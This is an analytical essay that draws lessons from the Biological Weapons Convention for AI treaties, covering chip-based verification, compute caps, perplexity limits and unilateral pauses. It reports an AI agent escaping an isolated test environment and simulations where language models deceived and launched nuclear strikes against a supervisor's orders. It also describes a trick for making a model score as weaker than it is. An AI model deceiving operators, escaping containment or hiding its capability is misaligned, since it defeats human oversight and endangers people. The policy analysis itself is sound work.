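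The penalty for violating the treaty was probably low. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union over Sverdlovsk but never filed a formal complaint with the Security Council. Even after Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States protested only in private. They had sensible reasons, but another government could have concluded that even a huge violation would bring little punishment.

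Inspections can also work by lowering *V*. Christopher Park, a retired State Department official, told Stone that inspections don't have to be perfect, but only have to "raise the cost of cheating". Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a specialist at George Mason University, added that a government may ruin its material if it has to move or hide it, and that even a delay is useful.

The condition assumes that a government decides as a single actor, but Ovchinnikov and the Soviet generals stood to gain laboratories and budgets while the whole country bore the risk of exposure. It also treats *V* as fixed, but a government that believes its rivals are cheating may come to value the weapons more.

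Meselson told Statecraft that the "rate-limiting step" towards biological weapons, a chemist's term for the slow step that sets the pace of a reaction, is the decision to have them. He argues that a treaty can affect that decision without inspectors, an argument he borrows from a friend who negotiated for the Soviet Union on chemical weapons. In his friend's example, most officials at a meeting favour a programme until someone from the foreign ministry asks what will happen if other countries find out. Heads of state need to believe one another, so a leader caught lying may lose much more than the weapons were worth.

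This is plausible, but the Soviet case counts against it. Gorbachev denied the programme to Western leaders who already had Pasechnik's account of it, and they went on dealing with him. Meselson also worries that weak inspections might do harm if critics could show they were easy to evade.

### What else inspectors would see

Inspections could raise the chance of exposing cheating, but the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that this remedy often fails because monitoring strong enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets that a rival could use in a war or an arms race.

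They first consider a deal without inspectors, in which the rival relies on spies, intercepted messages and satellites. In each period a cheating state has a chance λ of completing its weapons. If it does not succeed, the rival has a chance τ of catching it in the attempt. *S* is what both sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and the rival can use it to reward compliance. *G* is what the cheat gains from the weapons compared with being punished, and *k* is the price of trying. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, the deal can hold if:

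[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ (λ × *G*) − *k*

The left side is the chance of being caught cheating multiplied by the reward the cheater would lose. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that treaties limiting large warships worked between the world wars because spies could count the ships.

The model assumes that everyone learns at once when a state has succeeded in arming, which fits germ weapons badly, since the Soviet Union kept its arsenal hidden for years. If λ is 20 per cent and τ is 10 per cent, the chance of discovering cheating in each period is 28 per cent, but it falls to 8 per cent if successful programmes stay secret. On this reasoning, the convention never did much to restrain the Soviet Union, which agreed to it partly because it gave up so little by signing.

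Inspections raise the chance of detection, but Coe and Vaynman show that there must be enough monitoring to deter cheating, and not so much that the rival would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than that, no agreement with inspectors can work. If inspections revealed nothing a rival could exploit, some level of monitoring would always be enough, however strong the temptation to cheat.

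Biology narrows the gap between the least inspection that would detect cheating and the most that a state can safely allow. Detection requires extensive inspection because a weapons programme can be small and look like medical research. States can safely allow little inspection of military institutes, because inspectors at even a legitimate biodefence laboratory might learn which diseases the country's troops have no vaccine against. Drug companies worried instead about losing trade secrets, which does not make a country easier to attack. Coe and Vaynman's argument therefore explains the resistance of defence ministries better than that of industry.

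It also makes a refusal to admit inspectors ambiguous. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s, even after it had given up its weapons, because Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow the regime. Russia's closed military institutes may hide an offensive programme, as the United States believes, or weaknesses in Russia's defences, or both.

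## What does the case teach about governing AI?

Researchers who want international agreements on AI have studied the BWC because biology and AI are both dual use and hard to inspect. They mainly conclude that an agreement needs verification. The history supports this more strongly for some governments than for others, and an AI ban would be easier to check than a ban on germ weapons but much harder to accept.

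### Is verification essential?

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared the BWC with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of military and dual-use goods. They conclude that the lack of verification undermined the BWC. They also think AI could be so strategically valuable that any agreement on it will probably need effective verification.

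They wrongly credit the protocol that the United States rejected in 2001 to VEREX, which studied possible measures but did not negotiate a treaty. Treaties with inspectors have also failed, which is a bigger problem for their conclusion. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in 2022 Russia stopped inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons.

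In Iran's case, inspectors still affected what happened next. The IAEA found that Iran had broken its obligations, and UN sanctions followed. No organisation could make a similar finding about the Soviet germ programme, and Britain and the United States protested in private. Wasil and colleagues do not say so themselves, but their cases suggest that verification is useful partly because it produces findings that other governments accept.

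The United States kept the BWC's ban without inspectors, so the case does not show that every party needs inspecting. The argument for verifying an AI agreement depends less on the BWC's record than on the fact that all the main parties would give up something they value.

Nuclear arms control is a more encouraging precedent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, limiting American and Russian arsenals, and banning tests. Those systems had faced only a few known attempts at serious violations. Earlier versions did worse. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the inspections.

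All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. Baker therefore recommends that an AI agreement start with a limited system that has the authority to expand. The BWC's parties instead agreed on the ban and left inspections for later. They then needed consensus to create an inspectorate, and never reached it. The two histories suggest that an AI agreement would benefit more from a small inspectorate with room to grow than from a promise to negotiate a strong one.

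### How AI differs from a germ weapon

| | Biological weapons around 1970 | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Value to the owner** | Low for a country with nuclear weapons | High, both commercially and militarily |
| **Dual use** | Shared equipment, but little peaceful need for large stocks of agent | The same model can do civilian and military work |
| **Physical traces** | Few, since a small building may be enough | Many during training, few afterwards |
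| **Developers** | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| **Speed of change** | Slow compared with treaty talks | Fast compared with treaty talks |
| **Source of the danger** | Mainly what the owner intends | Also whether the owner can control it |

The most important difference between the two cases is the value of what would be given up. Nixon renounced a weapon that his own Defense Department considered redundant, while the most ambitious AI proposal would require giving up much more. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI much better than people at all mental tasks until it can be done safely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers such systems likely to cause human extinction. They admit that their treaty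 would forgo useful technology, give up the American lead, and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

Their answer is that a superintelligence nobody can control would be worth nothing to its owner. In 1969 the strategists lowered the value of germ weapons by pointing out that nuclear weapons did the same job. For AI, the argument has to rest on the danger to the builder. A government that accepts this argument has a selfish reason to hold back, but one that expects to control its systems will see an advantage that its rivals might gain first. Disagreeing about how hard AI is to control therefore also means disagreeing about whether a ban is possible. This is an inference from the two cases, though Scher and colleagues' proposal depends on a very similar claim.

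### Chips and vials

AI leaves much better physical evidence than biological weapons do, at least while developers are training large models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, by running huge amounts of data through it, which takes specialised chips that few companies can make. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends following the chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden data centres. UN inspectors exposed Iraq's germ programme in a similar way, by tracing imported growth media. Chips should be easier to trace, because hospitals everywhere buy growth media.

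Scher and colleagues' draft would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Suppose each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is roughly right for an H100. The time they would need to reach each limit is:

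- monitored limit: 10²² ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week
- banned limit: 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) = 62.5 million seconds, or about two years.

Someone with 16 hidden chips could therefore pass the lower limit in a week but would need two years to reach the higher one. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as many operations as the higher limit allows, so the same chips would need about eight years. Biology has no comparable bottleneck, because one vial of microbes can grow into a stockpile.

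AI's verification advantage over biology shrinks once a model has been trained. A trained model is a file, and anyone who steals it can copy it as easily as a laboratory can grow more of a germ. Running a model also takes far less computing than training it. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a data centre with strong security and close monitoring. A treaty that controls training would thus be easier to verify than the BWC, but one that bans possession of existing models might be just as hard to verify.

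Even the advantage in training could shrink. Developers can spread a training run over many small sites, and Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of about 5,000 chips might together carry out a large one. Better algorithms also get more from the same amount of computing. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every year (a hypothetical rate), then after three years a run at the ban's limit could achieve what takes eight times as much computing today, or twice what DeepSeek-R1 used. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well. That would bring back the BWC's problem, because a few people working on an algorithm leave little to inspect.

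Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied how governments might check declared uses of AI chips and look for undeclared ones. They considered only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and proposed six largely independent methods:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
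- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

They found plausible ways around every obstacle they identified, but nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technical tools. The methods that rely on people need the least preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

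The Soviet programme shows how much the usefulness of whistleblowers can vary. Pasechnik revealed a great deal, but only 14 years after the treaty took effect, and very few of the staff at Vector had clearance to know what the work was for. A secret AI project might also tell very few staff its purpose, though thousands of chips would be harder to explain to everyone else. Whistleblowers would be useful in addition to counting chips, but they would be a poor substitute for it.

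### Companies and the calendar

Henry Kissinger returned to arms control in 2023, in an article about AI with the political scientist Graham Allison. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises the differences that Kissinger and Allison saw between AI and nuclear weapons. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead that of AI. Nuclear weapons need large physical plants, but AI is digital. AI also changes much faster, so the technology may have changed by the time negotiators finish.

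Governments made the germ weapons, and drug companies entered the argument later, as owners of factories that inspectors might visit. With AI, companies make what a treaty would limit. A government can regulate companies on its own territory, as Article IV of the BWC requires for germ weapons. But officials depend on the companies for much of what they know about AI, whereas in 1969 the White House could get a second opinion on Fort Detrick from Pentagon analysts and scientists with clearances.

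Some companies have offered to let outsiders in. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This would be more access than Russia gave Western visitors in the 1990s. But as in Russia, the host would decide how long the arrangement lasted, unless a law or treaty governed it.

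The slow pace of negotiation is a harder problem. Nearly seven years passed between Britain's first proposal in 1968 and the BWC's entry into force, and later talks on a protocol failed after six and a half years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the verification methods they studied need years of research before they can be used. If governments wait for an agreement before paying for this research, the tools may arrive too late. Baker, drawing on nuclear history, also recommended preparing early.

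### Can a treaty ban AI by its purpose?

The BWC's general purpose criterion has remained useful because it depends on why a country holds an agent rather than which agent it is. A similar rule for AI might ban any system meant for a forbidden use, such as launching nuclear weapons without human approval. It could work for some military uses, although Fujimoto and Benz point out that civilian and military AI are technically difficult to tell apart. Weapons makers have also partnered with the companies that build the most advanced general models.

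Scher and colleagues worry most that a developer with good intentions will lose control of a system, and a purpose test would not address that danger. A treaty that does has to limit what developers build, whatever their purpose, so it needs something to measure. The BWC's parties had good reason to distrust numerical limits, because a small permitted stock can seed a large forbidden one. A small training run is usually less dangerous than a large one, so a numerical limit makes more sense for AI.

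It is hard to know what to measure. A cap on computing is fairly easy to check but misses improvements in algorithms. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure closer to what a model can do. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's post did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

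The measure they favour is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. It shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a large body of writing. Suppose a test text has *N* pieces, and the model gave probability *p* to each piece that actually came next. Then:

loss = −(1/*N*) × (sum of ln *p* over all the pieces)

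perplexity = *e* to the power of the loss

Lower perplexity means better predictions. Perplexity has an advantage over a computing cap because it also falls when algorithms improve. For this reason, an observer quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought it much better than computing alone.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but objected that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as writing code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, gives the scores of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal scale of general ability.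 GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argued that developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, with almost no effort. For example, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.8, which is a perplexity of about 6.0, and one piece of text in a hundred contains a Z. The developer trains the model to treat those pieces as nearly impossible, which adds 20 to the loss on each of them. The average loss rises by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, to 2.0, and the perplexity rises to about 7.4. The model now looks much weaker, although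 it can still reason and write code by choosing other words.

An inspector who knew about this trick could remove the letter from the test, but a developer could think of other tricks. Larsen and colleagues still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, because it is at least a definite number. They would make it one of several limits. Kaplan's other objection is that companies held back in pretraining would do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce systems that depart from human intentions. He would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

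The BWC's rule covers nearly everything it should, but inspectors can rarely prove a violation. A perplexity limit would produce a clear result that might not mean much. An AI treaty could combine the two approaches by setting numerical limits and banning any attempt to evade them. Inspectors would have a number to check, and a developer that hid a model's ability could not claim to have followed the rules. This combination is an inference from the two cases, and enforcing the ban on evasion would still depend partly on proving intent.

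### How a limit would end

The BWC has no planned end, because nobody expects germ weapons to become safe or useful, whereas most proposed limits on AI are temporary. Finke compared eight international agreements and found that none set out conditions under which the whole agreement would lapse. They mainly cover what happens when one country wants to leave. The BWC lets a party leave with three months' notice, and none ever has. That is weak evidence that the parties are satisfied, since the Soviet Union could stay in the treaty and cheat with less political damage than leaving would have caused.

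Finke recommends a five-year cap on training. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a period chosen because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about that long. Finke warns that companies with money at stake would work hard to satisfy the conditions, whether or not doing so served the conditions' purpose. Such gaming could therefore affect the end of an agreement as well as its daily operation.

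### When does restraint spread?

Nixon renounced biological weapons first and negotiated a treaty afterwards. In February 2026 Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Critics who signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that November cited the decision as a reason not to trust the company. The comparison between the two decisions is limited, because Nixon still had nuclear weapons after giving up biological ones, while an AI company that stops training has no substitute for its next model.

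Germ weapons were worth so little to the United States that renouncing them could make sense even if it lowered the chance of their spread by only a few percentage points. Suppose an AI company would lose twice as much if rivals raced ahead dangerously as its next model is worth to it. Pausing would then make sense only if it cut the chance of such a race by at least 50 percentage points, which one company among several could hardly expect to do. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a sincere company might refuse to pause alone.

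Writers on AI expect the same difficulty between countries. Baker and colleagues argue that states might not limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, because acting alone could put them at a disadvantage. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause could last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from an isolated test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". It now argues for shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

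Other countries copied Nixon's public commitment more readily than his behaviour. His renunciation helped to produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which most countries eventually joined. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972, yet Wasil and colleagues date the start of Biopreparat's work to 1973. For AI, this suggests that a unilateral pause is most likely to help when whoever pauses gives up little, others can see the pause, and negotiations follow quickly. A company well ahead of its rivals, for example, gives up little in a short pause because it can still be in front afterwards.

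Companies could also make conditional promises, such as to stop at a certain point if named competitors do the same. A company that makes such a promise gives up little if its competitors refuse, and the offer tests whether they mean it when they say they want to slow down. Anthropic already links a slower pace to coordination, and says it would expect its figures on AI development to change if companies coordinated. But conditional promises work only if everyone can tell when the conditions are met, which again requires a measure that is hard to fake.

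### Who describes the danger

In 1969 biologists knew how germs behave, but a president could not decide from that alone whether the country needed biological weapons. Strategists could explain why a nuclear power gained little from them, but relied on biologists for the facts that the weapons were slow, unreliable and cheap. Meselson was most effective when he used both kinds of argument.

AI researchers and arms control specialists may need each other, as biologists and arms control specialists did in 1969. The exchange over perplexity was mainly about whether the number measures the right thing. Altman and Brockman's post left out who would check compliance and how to punish violations, questions an arms control negotiator would ask early. But negotiators could easily write a limit into a treaty without realising that developers had already found a way around it. The parallel with 1969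 is an inference, since neither Altman and Brockman nor Kaplan draws it.

Fujimoto and Benz argue for joint work, though they draw mainly on nuclear history. They work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and presented their paper at a leading machine learning conference in 2026. They say that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before but is not ready for military AI, because nobody has fully defined the new dangers or found a way to verify limits on them. They argue that AI researchers must therefore take a leading role in the technical work.

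Their evidence includes simulations in which language models made decisions for imaginary countries. In a 2024 experiment, all five models tested tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 later models also found deception and catastrophic choices, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders. Simulations do not show how a military would use a model, and developers have since released much more capable ones. But the results point to a problem the BWC never had. If a country relies on a system that may deceive its operators, the country could break an agreement without any official deciding to.

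Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to develop tools to verify military AI without exposing secrets, and to test whether limits on computing would reduce military risks. They also want AI researchers to learn how arms control specialists think about deterrence and verification. They cite the Pugwash conferences as an example of scientists helping to reduce the role of nuclear weapons. Meselson's career supports this part of their proposal, because Pugwash and the Harvard seminar introduced him to people who knew how governments made decisions.

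They treat the BWC as a hard case. They think verification failed because so many governments and companies had a stake in it, research had spread around the world, and most biological research is dual use. They expect military AI to be harder still, since software is intangible and changes quickly. They are probably right about finished software, but they understate the advantage of being able to count chips. Elsewhere in the paper, they call for limits on computing precisely because chips can be counted.

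### Too many nuclear lessons

Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that they rely on the nuclear analogy and use nuclear policy as a stand-in for policy on chemical and biological weapons too. They chose it because the stakes are comparable, it offers the longest record of rivals verifying agreements, and AI researchers already know something about deterrence. This choice can hide a difference between nuclear and biological arms control. Most nuclear treaties between the superpowers limited weapons that both sides meant to keep, while the BWC abolished a weapon that the United States had decided it could do without.

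The Joint Chiefs assumed that the way to stop biological weapons was to threaten their owners with retaliation, but Nixon's civilian advisers rejected that assumption. People who think first of nuclear weapons may assume the same about any dangerous technology. One current proposal, which Fujimoto and Benz describe as a prominent example of arms control for military AI, would have countries deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The proposal may have merits, but the BWC's history is a reason to ask first whether anyone needs the threatened response.

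Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy say that AI is a general technology rather than a weapon, that it is harder to detect, that companies and other private groups play a large part in developing it, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz answers that an imperfect comparison can still be useful because it can supply concepts, warn against failed policies, and make ambitious ideas easier to discuss. By this reasoning, the BWC is worth studying even if a company cannot do what Nixon did, because we can learn from the reasons it cannot.

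In an example from Hatz's review, the United States offered in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused, apparently because it thought the plan would preserve American dominance. The companies' proposals could meet the same objection, because an AI limit set just above what the leading company has already built could look unfair to everyone behind it. The British proposal on germ weapons avoided this objection by asking every country to give up the same thing.

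### What the experts stand to gain

Experts may also have their own interests. Ovchinnikov wanted money for Soviet biology, Meselson could oppose germ weapons with little harm to his laboratory, and American chemists fought the Geneva Protocol alongside parts of their industry. All of them had real expertise, but it did not determine which side they took.

Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that sell it. Altman runs one of the companies that a limit would restrain, and Kaplan co-founded another. A limit could cost such people a lot of money or protect them by holding back their competitors, so it is hard to predict whether their interests will lead them to favor or oppose one. Kaplan's criticism of perplexity may be entirely right, as the example of the missing letter suggests, but outsiders should still check it. But Pachocki published figures that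 he said would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, which is some evidence of good faith.

Independent researchers have interests too. Scholars who recommend years of work on verification may hope to receive grants for it, and government laboratories would probably do some of it. Excluding everyone with a stake would leave few people who understand the systems. ACDA addressed a similar problem in 1963 by hiring Meselson for the summer, which let him question the Army's experts without depending on them for a job. Governments could do the same for AI by paying outside scientists to examine the companies' strongest models and report what they find.
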